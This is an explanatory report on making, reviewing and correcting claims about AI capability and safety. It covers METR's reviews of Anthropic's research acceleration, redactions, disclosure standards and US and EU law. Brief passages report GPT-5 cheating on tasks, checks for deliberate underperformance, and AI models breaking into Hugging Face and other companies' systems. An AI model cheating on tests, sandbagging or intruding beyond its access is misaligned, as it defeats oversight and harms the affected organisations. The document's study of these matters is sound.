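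Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal and a gradable result) about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

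Thezvi points out that with public models alone, someone could still argue that one model, Mythos, had caused a one-time jump without changing the underlying pace. Anthropic had finished training three more models between July and October, and that argument became much harder to make once METR added these unreleased models to the chart.

Brinsa notes that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the error in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. Rodriguez describes the same checks more favorably, reporting that almost every reanalysis came out near two. The philosopher Toby Ord read the chart differently, suggesting that Mythos gained a one-off boost from a much larger training run and that the lasting speed-up is only about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris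 replied that the benchmark scores were just the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic had not redacted, and not the main reason for its conclusion.

METR's "twice as fast" and Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" also measure different things. METR compared October 2026 with an earlier period, whatever the cause of the change, while Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI. METR's subjective estimate is that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the rise, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would then be making research roughly 1.7 times as fast. So METR's headline doesn't show that Anthropic's statement was false in August, and with a range of 1.3 to 3, it could hardly show that the statement was true.

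Staff impressions would have given a far larger number. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees reported on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very loose evidence, in line with its doubts about the earlier survey. An employee can set up ten experiments in an afternoon and still wait a week for the computers to run them.

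### Anthropic's reply

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, responded on the day METR published. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

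Five days later, in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy covers speed-ups the company observes or expects, so a statement about how fast research was moving in August could not have been enough to show whether the threshold was met. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic had not announced what it would do in response, only that it was evaluating the implications.

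### Who controls what the reviewer publishes

The terms of access determine what a reviewer can find out and how much of it readers see. METR's terms with Anthropic changed considerably within a year.

| Work by METR | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the R&D section of the February report (spring 2026) | A private supplement, the survey questions, and answers to METR's questions | Redact sensitive information or veto publication. It did neither. |
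| Review of the misalignment section of the August report (October 2026) | The internal version of the risk report | Redact any part or veto publication. It did neither. |
| Study of R&D acceleration (November 2026) | The private risk report, scores for unreleased models, training measurements and staff interviews | Redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. |
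| Embedded team (announced October 2026) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, with some exceptions | Require narrowly defined redactions. It has no veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices. |

A mutual nondisclosure agreement covered the spring review, so Anthropic had to approve the text before METR could publish it. For later reviews, METR wanted to drop Anthropic's general veto and keep only its review for redactions. METR was allowed to say publicly that a review was under way, which was a useful safeguard because people would have known a review was missing if Anthropic had blocked the result.

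Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under a similar veto in October for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight because it relied solely on the internal report. After feedback from Anthropic, they made small clarifications and small changes to wording and method, but say they changed none of their conclusions.

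Even if a developer never uses its veto, a reviewer who knows the company can block publication may write more gently. METR's spring review shows little sign of this, since METR told Anthropic that the company's evidence was inadequate. The two reviews in the table that Anthropic could have blocked also came out without redactions, while the study with much deeper access lost most of its best evidence. Reviewers with deeper access learn more that the developer has commercial reasons to hide.

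A reviewer who has seen the redacted passages can tell readers which ones matter. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared its draft with and without redactions so that METR could compare them. METR (2026) also worked from an unredacted text when it reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. In the spring review of the R&D section, however, METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave its internal evidence out of the public report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from the November study, includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. It explains that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

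### Reviewers with desks in the building

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it would let outsiders see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. Its conditions include that evaluators have expertise in how tests go wrong and hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

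*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, describes the terms of METR's access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic withheld.

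In the spring review, METR worked from documents that Anthropic sent and from correspondence with the company, which is how it learned of the missing survey answer. A reviewer with an account on the internal systems can also find problems that nobody inside thought to mention. Exceptions to that access still matter, because a team that cannot see how a model is built may struggle to judge whether a new design explains a jump in its abilities.

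Not every outside reviewer at Anthropic gets these terms. The company is developing three tiers of reviewer. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Middle-tier reviewers see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. METR is in the highest tier. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report, is in the lowest, though Anthropic said it would consider widening SecureBio's access afterwards. Calling all of this "independent review" on a product page would be accurate but would obscure large differences in access and freedom to publish, so a reader should check the reviewer's tier.

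Anthropic reached these terms under some pressure. According to the same story, Reuters had reported that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had called on developers to allow private staff interviews, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and access limits.

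### Reviews at OpenAI and elsewhere

METR's work on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, combined testing with information from the developer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to read the reasoning GPT-5 wrote while doing tasks. This revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Test scores alone might not have exposed the cheating or supported that conclusion.

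OpenAI also answered METR's "assurance checklist" of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's abilities and its monitoring results were not misleading. This method takes little effort and lets a developer keep its records private, but it is weaker than inspection because the reviewer has to take the developer's word for what it cannot see. A false answer would at least be a specific statement that others could later hold against the developer.

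That same summer, METR commented on OpenAI's safety work for gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download. OpenAI had tried to estimate the worst case by retraining the larger model for dangerous tasks, and it asked outside experts to review its method. Such criticism is most useful before release, because a developer cannot take back a model that people have already copied.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. All four companies took part. METR stated that, except where the report notes otherwise, none of them had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Assessing several developers together also makes it harder for readers to mistake one company's openness for a sign of unusual danger.

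### What readers still take on trust

In the November study, METR could share its main conclusions about risk but not most of the evidence that had persuaded it. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". For example, METR saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power or ideas, that would stop progress from accelerating. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders can't check how hard METR looked or whether it missed a bottleneck.

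This matters more because METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Another team might have read the same records differently, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

McCandlish's argument for secrecy is strongest for the techniques that make research faster, since a competitor could copy them. It is weaker for a summary number, because a rival would learn little about how to speed up its research from seeing 1.97 instead of "not yet by a factor of 2". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

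Outsiders can still test the public part of the evidence. Rodriguez mentions an economist, Karthik Tadepalli, who used public data to check one objection to METR's result, that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past. Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's finding but ended up convinced by it. A reviewer who cites METR's study should therefore describe the benchmark trend as partly checked by outsiders, and the 80% share that METR attributes to AI as a judgment by people who saw evidence not available to readers.

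The developer also decides which reviewers get access. METR accepts no payment and is funded by donations, but the companies it evaluates give it access and free model tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering. A reviewer that wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism. METR's published findings show no obvious softening, but nobody can know what a reviewer Anthropic did not choose would have written. Federal and state investigators can demand records without the developer's permission, though usually only after something has gone wrong.

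The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint members of the company's board, may request an outside review of a risk report but had not done so for the August one. Such a request would at least take the decision to hold a review away from the managers whose claims are being examined.

*Don't Trust the Process*, by Paris and colleagues, argues that restricted access makes misrepresentation easier. Inside reviews only partly remove that restriction. In the November study, METR worked from records that Anthropic chose to hand over, and a dishonest company could have withheld the ones that mattered. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, and the private report it supplied was less flattering than the public one. Still, the study was much better suited to catching honest overconfidence than fraud.

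Developers that publish less also risk less criticism from reviewers. METR could criticise the 16-person survey because Anthropic had stated a conclusion and cited the survey as its basis. A company that released an equally capable model with no risk report would have given METR no claim to rate. Similarly, the November news that Anthropic had doubled its pace came out because Anthropic had opened its records, and readers learned nothing comparable about its rivals. If openness brings only bad headlines, other companies will disclose less. However, investors may well welcome the news that a company about to sell shares is improving its products twice as fast.

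One remedy is to audit every developer in the same way. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines such an audit as rigorous third-party checking of developers' safety and security claims, and of their practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to private information. Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone is not enough, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They propose four assurance levels, from time-limited audits of a system to continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive its auditors.

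METR's spring review resembles the lowest of those levels, since a small team spent under two months on one section of one report. The embedded team comes closer to continuous checking, but it would need more than desks and laptops to reach the highest level, because a company that wanted to deceive its auditors could still keep records on systems they cannot open.

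## Writing, qualifying and correcting claims

The person who writes a model card usually already has the developer's evidence, which an outside reviewer may need months and a legal agreement to see. Authors can therefore fix most overstated claims before publication. Several voluntary standards can help, though most deal more with the details around a result than with the sentence that reports it.

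### What the voluntary standards cover

Many developers still publish model cards in roughly the form that Mitchell and colleagues presented in 2019. A developer can fill in every field and still begin the card by calling the model "state of the art".

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, requires authors to submit a checklist with each paper. The first question is whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. Authors may mention larger ambitions as long as it is clear that the paper doesn't achieve them, and they may answer "no" if they explain why. Because authors assess their own claims, the question does little to prevent deliberate exaggeration, though it can help them notice exaggeration they didn't intend.

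*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a more specialised standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it because developers cite such tests to support important claims about risk but give very different amounts of detail about them. Developers can use STREAM as a checklist while writing a report, and outsiders can use it to score the result. The first version covers only benchmark tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies it to three reports from spring 2025. All three were published before the standard, so any gaps do not mean that developers broke a commitment to follow it.

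*Audit Cards* recommends that anyone who tests a model, with any kind of test, report who they are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. It also recommends that testers justify their choices and state their assumptions and limits.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a practice on reporting "qualified claims" in AI 800-2, its draft guide to benchmark tests. According to the summary in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), evaluators should publish the uncertainty in their scores and not stretch results beyond what the benchmark covers. They should also record whether a benchmark measures the ability they care about or only a proxy for it. A related NIST document, AI 800-3, uses results from 22 models to demonstrate a statistical method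 that, NIST reports, often measures uncertainty in scores more precisely than current techniques.

NIST's AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft, based on its public record. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on January 30, 2026 as an initial public draft of voluntary practices, and comments closed on March 31. In July, Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, still linked to the draft. A vendor that advertises "NIST-compliant testing" based on AI 800-2 would be overstating, because NIST has only suggested the practices.

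The network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results, although many claims first exceed their evidence at that stage. NIST is extending its own work to other kinds of test. On November 24, it opened a second draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment until February 22. Uplift is the extra ability people gain from using AI.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft's practice on qualified claims and asks NIST to go further. It draws on tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs and each task repeated five times. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability, which includes giving the same result each time and coping with reworded instructions, improved only slightly. A developer therefore cannot call a new model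 "more reliable" based on higher accuracy alone. The comment describes these findings as preliminary because the tests used few benchmarks.

They also want developers to state whether a claim assumes that a person checks the output. An agent that is right 90% of the time might be a useful assistant to an accountant but a poor replacement for one.

### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the newest edition, suggests that developers disclose less than half of what researchers would like to know. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company publishes the size of its training data. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The edition dates from December 2025, before GPT-6 Astra and the Claude 5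 models.

The fall in scores is partly due to changes in the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team made the criteria for several indicators stricter, and both of the lowest scorers were new to the index. However, scores also fell for companies already in the index. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between 2 and 6. Some companies stopped publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

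Most companies published results from many tests of their flagship models, but they often explained their methods in too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers could not tell whether high scores came partly from memorized answers.

The index measures disclosure, not accuracy, so a company can earn a point by publishing a wrong figure. IBM's score of 95 means that a reviewer would find much more to check at IBM than at xAI, but it doesn't show that IBM's claims are more accurate. Scores also depend on effort, since companies that prepared their own transparency reports did considerably better.

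*Audit Cards* has the same limit. It rated 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how thoroughly they covered each topic, so a report could earn full marks on outside review by openly stating and justifying that it had none. Only 7 of the 20 specified the testers' access or resources. Three covered how the testers were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and these mostly discussed the people hired as a human comparison group. Four documents from Google DeepMind scored from 0.56 to 1.44 out of 2, so a reader cannot infer how thorough one report is from another by the same company.

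### Wording a claim

Authors should put the version, the date and the conditions that change the result most in the same sentence as the number, because people who quote a result usually copy one sentence. For GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the sentence that gives the score should also name the harness. The reasoning setting, which mattered little in that harness, can go in a linked table.

The author should also state what would make the result out of date. *Audit Cards* suggests events such as substantial further training, a changed component or a new use. None of the 20 reports included such a condition.

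Verbs cause as much trouble as numbers. "Blocks" is a general promise, while "blocked" reports what happened in a test.

| What the author has | Wording that fits | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| One test | "It blocked 496 of 500 requests in our test." | "It blocks harmful requests." |
| Five varied tests | "It blocked 97% to 99% in five tests." | "It consistently blocks 99%." |
| A change with several possible causes | "Missed requests fell after the update." | "The update reduced missed requests." |
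| A design that nobody has tested | "We wrote it for schools but have not tested it there." | "It is designed to protect schools." |

The phrase "designed to" is tempting because it is usually true. Many readers will take it to mean that the product works as intended, so an author who uses it should also say whether anyone has checked that it does.

Authors should report failures beside successes, as counts where possible. "Blocked 496 and missed 4" is hardly longer than "blocked 99.2%", and it shows readers how large the test was. They should also describe the pattern of failures. The Princeton University researchers point out that two agents with the same accuracy can fail differently. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, a customer can give those tasks to a person, but if the failures change each time, the customer has to check everything. In a customer service test, the researchers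 used full records of the agents' work to find that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which accuracy scores alone would not have shown.

Readers also need to know who ran a test, who paid for it and what stake they had in the result. Wan and colleagues set a good example in the index, where they disclose in three sentences that Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. Readers can then decide whether it matters.

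Each claim should link to the supporting passage in a saved version of the source, rather than to a project's home page. If the evidence is confidential, the author can say that it exists, who has seen it and why it is private. When an author writes "our tests show" with no link or explanation, readers can't tell whether the evidence is confidential or doesn't exist.

Statements about plans should use the future tense and give a date. The scam filter company from earlier could write, "We plan to have a specialist start reviewing flagged texts in March 2027. Nobody reviews them now." Without the second sentence, a hurried reader may assume that some review already happens.

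### The README rewritten

The table applies these rules to the README for the invented chatbot filter. It assumes that the maintainers ran their test in February 2026, paid the security firm themselves and never measured how many harmless messages the filter blocks.

| Claim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Blocks 99.2% of harmful requests" | "In our own test in February 2026, version 1.0 blocked 496 of 500 harmful requests in English and missed 4. We have not tested version 1.4 or measured how many harmless messages the filter blocks." |
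| B | "outperforms every commercial filter" | "In our own comparison, it blocked more harmful requests than the two commercial filters we tried." |
| C | "Independently audited" | "A security firm that we paid checked our web server. Nobody outside the project has audited the filter." |
| D | "recommended by a national standards body" | Deleted |
| E | "Safe for children" | "We have not tested the filter with children or on the requests they make. Do not use it as their only protection." |

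Each rewritten claim would also link to the relevant log or report, and claim B would name the two rival products and their versions. Claim D has to be removed because no rewording would fix it. "We follow the standards body's advice" would be a new claim that needs its own evidence. The slogan "Built for a kinder internet" can stay, since nobody will rely on it.

The new text is longer and less exciting, and the maintainers may fear losing users to a project that makes bolder claims. They could avoid some of this loss by testing more, which is often a better fix for a weak claim than adding a caveat. Rerunning the 500 prompts on version 1.4 and adding 1,000 harmless messages would remove both limits in the second sentence of claim A.

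### Too many caveats

An author who has been criticised for overstatement may overcorrect and produce something like this.

> Results may vary. Subject to the limitations of our methodology, version 1.0 may have blocked approximately 99.2% of a non-exhaustive set of prompts, which does not guarantee performance in all languages, settings or deployments.

Everything in this text is true, but it is less useful than the rewritten claim A because it leaves out that the maintainers tested only English. Readers who see enough text like this stop reading caveats, including important ones.

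A simple test of a caveat is whether the writer can name a reader who would act differently after reading it. "We tested English only" passes, because a Spanish-language helpline would look for another filter, but "No test covers every situation" does not. Liao and colleagues' readers applied a similar standard when they judged that a careful reader would learn nothing new from most of the qualifications AI models had added to research papers.

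The result and its main condition should come first, followed by the limits that could change a decision, most serious first. Minor conditions can go in the linked log. In the rewritten README, the warning about children should therefore come right after claim A, before the comparison and the audit. A school administrator who reads only the first few lines will then learn that the filter did well in English tests and that nobody has tested it for pupils.

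Order matters even more in long documents. *Audit Cards* reports interviews with ten experts, some of whom said that policymakers have little time for evaluation reports and often read them at a high level. A system card that lists 30 accurate limitations could still mislead these readers if the most important one is nineteenth. The summary should include the worst important result as well as the average one. Simula criticized Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on this point.

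### Correcting a published claim

A reviewer who finds an overstated claim should first send the author the exact words, the version of the document, the passage in the source and a suggested replacement, so the author has something specific to fix or dispute. For claim D, the message could be short.

> Your README for version 1.4 describes the filter as "recommended by a national standards body". The page you link to names no product, and I found no recommendation elsewhere on the body's site. Is there another source? If not, please remove the sentence. I plan to publish my review on 1 December.

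For an open-source project, the reviewer can usually post the finding in the repository's public issue tracker, so that other users see it too. A private message is better if the finding would help someone get past the filter. A few weeks is a fair deadline for volunteers who have other jobs, but a reviewer can reasonably shorten it to days if people may be relying on a dangerous claim. Some authors are hard to contact. Only 5 of the 20 reports in *Audit Cards* gave the public a way to send feedback and corrections.

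Letting an author reply is partly a courtesy, but it also brings out evidence. For the first Transparency Index, in 2023, researchers scored ten companies on public information and let them contest the scores before publication. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports first, and the companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. A reviewer should change a verdict when the author supplies evidence, but an assurance that the claim is true is not enough. If the two still disagree, the reviewer can publish the reply next to the finding. For its spring review of Anthropic's report, METR published both its original assessment and one updated for the planned corrections.

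Authors can fix a spelling mistake without noting it, but when they change a number, the scope of a claim or a safety statement, they should record the date, the old and new wording, and the reason.

> 9 November 2026: We removed "recommended by a national standards body". The page we cited gives general advice and does not name any product. We also narrowed our claims about blocking rates, rival filters, audits and children. The earlier text is available here.

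The earlier text should stay readable because people have already acted on it. An agency that chose the filter because it was supposedly recommended needs to be able to show what it relied on, and a reviewer's verdict is hard to understand if the sentence it judged is gone. Code repositories keep old versions automatically, but few visitors search the history, so the correction note has to be visible on the front page. An ordinary web page may have no public history except copies saved by an archive.

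The maintainers also have to correct the copies of claim D. They should withdraw their press release and write to the outlets that repeated the claim, or it will keep turning up in searches.

The changes that Fortune found in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra are a poor example of a correction, because someone who had copied the original hallucination rate would have had no reason to check it again. The new figures may well be more accurate, and fixing a figure quickly is better than leaving it wrong. But a dated line under the results with the old figures and the reason for the change would have solved most of the problem.

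Anthropic did better in September with its follow-up on the Claude models that broke into real companies' systems. It disclosed a fourth incident that its July search had missed, withdrew part of its explanation for the models' behaviour, and published the experiments that had changed its view. Both corrections made the company look worse. But they took more than a month to appear, and July news stories that report three incidents are still online.

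## What the law requires and how it has been enforced

A developer that corrects an overstated claim on its own initiative faces little more than embarrassment, but if a regulator acts first, the claim can lead to a court order or a fine. Most of the law that applies predates AI by decades, and much of it covers honest mistakes as well as lies.

### The general rules

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, on a point that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove intent, so in the invented case of the scam filter, it would not matter whether the marketing team left out "at its strictest setting" carelessly or deliberately.

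The FTC set out the duty of substantiation in a 1984 policy statement. A company needs a reasonable basis for each objective claim before making it, so a test run after the FTC contacts the company comes too late. The amount of evidence required depends on the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting the evidence, and what experts in the field would expect. A company that sells drug-dose software therefore needs better evidence than one that recommends films.

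A company that says it has evidence for a claim must have that evidence. If the scam filter company writes "tests show that our filter catches 92% of scam texts", it needs tests that show this, and an engineer's well-founded opinion is not enough.

Lawyers are still unsure how much testing an AI claim needs. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), expects the standard to involve information about how the model was trained and tested. The rules also cover sales to other businesses. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, notes that many of the FTC's recent cases on AI claims concern business customers, and that the agency has charged vendors who supplied misleading sales material for others to use. A company that gives resellers a product page with inflated claims can therefore be liable for how they use it.

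Securities law covers what companies tell investors. The speaker's state of mind matters more here, because investors who sue for fraud generally have to show that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about it, which lawyers call scienter. In 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the US markets, brought its first cases over false claims about using AI. The defendants were investment advisers. Investors also sue, and Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up from about 7 in 2023.

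Competitors can sue over false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal statute. They often have the skill to test a rival's claim and a strong motive to do it. The juice maker POM Wonderful, for example, sued Coca-Cola over a pomegranate drink. POM won a Supreme Court ruling in 2014 that let its suit go ahead, but a jury sided with Coca-Cola in 2016, although *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the suit as successful. The FTC had also challenged POM's own health claims.

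Much of the routine oversight happens outside the courts. The National Advertising Division, a US industry body, reviews advertisements and makes recommendations that lack the force of law. According to Fleischaker, the division repeatedly objects to practices in AI advertising such as selling features before they exist, showing demonstrations that the product cannot consistently match, and basing productivity claims on users' impressions instead of measurements.

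### Cases about accuracy and capability

The FTC's case against Workado is the closest real counterpart to the scam filter. Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI program wrote a text. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), it claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC alleged that the model behind the tool had learned to classify only academic content. Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025) reports the FTC's allegation that Workado advertised training on blog posts and Wikipedia entries but used academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT.

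According to the FTC, independent testing put the accuracy of Workado's detection tool at 53% on general-purpose content, so it "did no better than a coin toss" (quoted in the National Law Review). If the tool really was 98% accurate on academic abstracts, the company's mistake was to apply that result to all kinds of writing. In 2025 the FTC gave final approval to an order that forbids Workado to advertise the accuracy of its detection products without competent and reliable evidence. Because Workado settled, no court evaluated the 53% figure, and it remains the agency's allegation.

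Texas brought a similar case over medical software in September 2024. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals a program that summarises patients' conditions and treatment. It had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, said his investigators had found that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed that if it advertised such measures, it would either explain what they meant and how it calculated them or have an independent auditor check them.

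A reviewer could have questioned the Pieces figure with arithmetic alone. By the rule of three, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to show a rate below one in 100,000. Someone with medical training would have to do much of that checking, and would first need a definition of "severe".

Two cases from 2025 concern bolder claims. In August the FTC sued Air AI, which sold software that it said could replace human customer service staff. The agency alleged that the company misled small businesses about likely earnings and refunds, and that some customers lost as much as $250,000. In April federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They allege that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed the app's purchases, when contractors in the Philippines did the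 work and the automation rate was effectively zero. If the prosecutors are right, an investor could have discovered this from the system's logs, without a benchmark.

The FTC has also reversed itself once. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, the maker of a writing assistant, because the tool could produce detailed product reviews from almost no input, which made it easy for customers to post fake reviews. In December 2025 the agency set the order aside, concluding that its complaint had not met the requirements of the FTC Act and that the order burdened AI innovation. The case concerned what customers might do with the tool, not an accuracy claim by Rytr, so the reversal does not show that the FTC has relaxed the duty to substantiate such claims.

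Fleischaker counts more than a dozen FTC cases on AI washing begun in 2025. This is a law firm's tally, and the total depends on whether it includes ordinary money-making schemes that used AI as bait. Either way, it is small compared with the number of AI products on sale, so most overstated claims never come before a regulator.

### Duties for the makers of the most powerful models

California was the first state to specifically ban false safety statements by AI developers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its published safety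 framework.

The definitions make the ban narrow. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large one also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. SB 53 therefore does not cover inflated claims about medical accuracy or safety for teenagers, which are left to general consumer laws.

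The ban has an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer writes that its safeguards stop requests for help with nerve agents. If its staff ran sensible tests that missed a flaw, the exception probably protects the company. If they believed the claim but had tested nothing, they acted in good faith but may not have acted reasonably. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, legislators added this exception late, in amendments that also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

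SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role third parties played. A system card can serve as this report. Developers may redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says employees can now report materially false statements about a framework to the authorities.

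In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This was the first serious test of SB 53, and the law did not cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is largely because of how the law defines a reportable incident. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the other categories require catastrophic harm, stolen or altered model weights that lead to injury, or deception of the developer that raises catastrophic risk. In August, OpenAI asked the state to amend the law to require developers to monitor models for this sort of incident during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

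New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Pao and colleagues describe duties much like California's, including a published framework and a transparency report, but developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. They may not make materially false or misleading statements in their reports to the state. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

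The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. Since August 2025 their makers have had to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the models, and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, including for giving it incorrect or misleading information. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

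### Filings as a yardstick for marketing

Regulators and investors can compare a developer's advertising with any document it files under these laws. Pao and colleagues, partners at a law firm that advises companies, imagine a transparency report that describes incident reporting for one family of models. If the chief executive then tells investors that the company has robust incident reporting "across all AI systems", the report is evidence that the statement is overstated. The lawyers advise companies to search their public statements for words such as "all", "every" and "fully".

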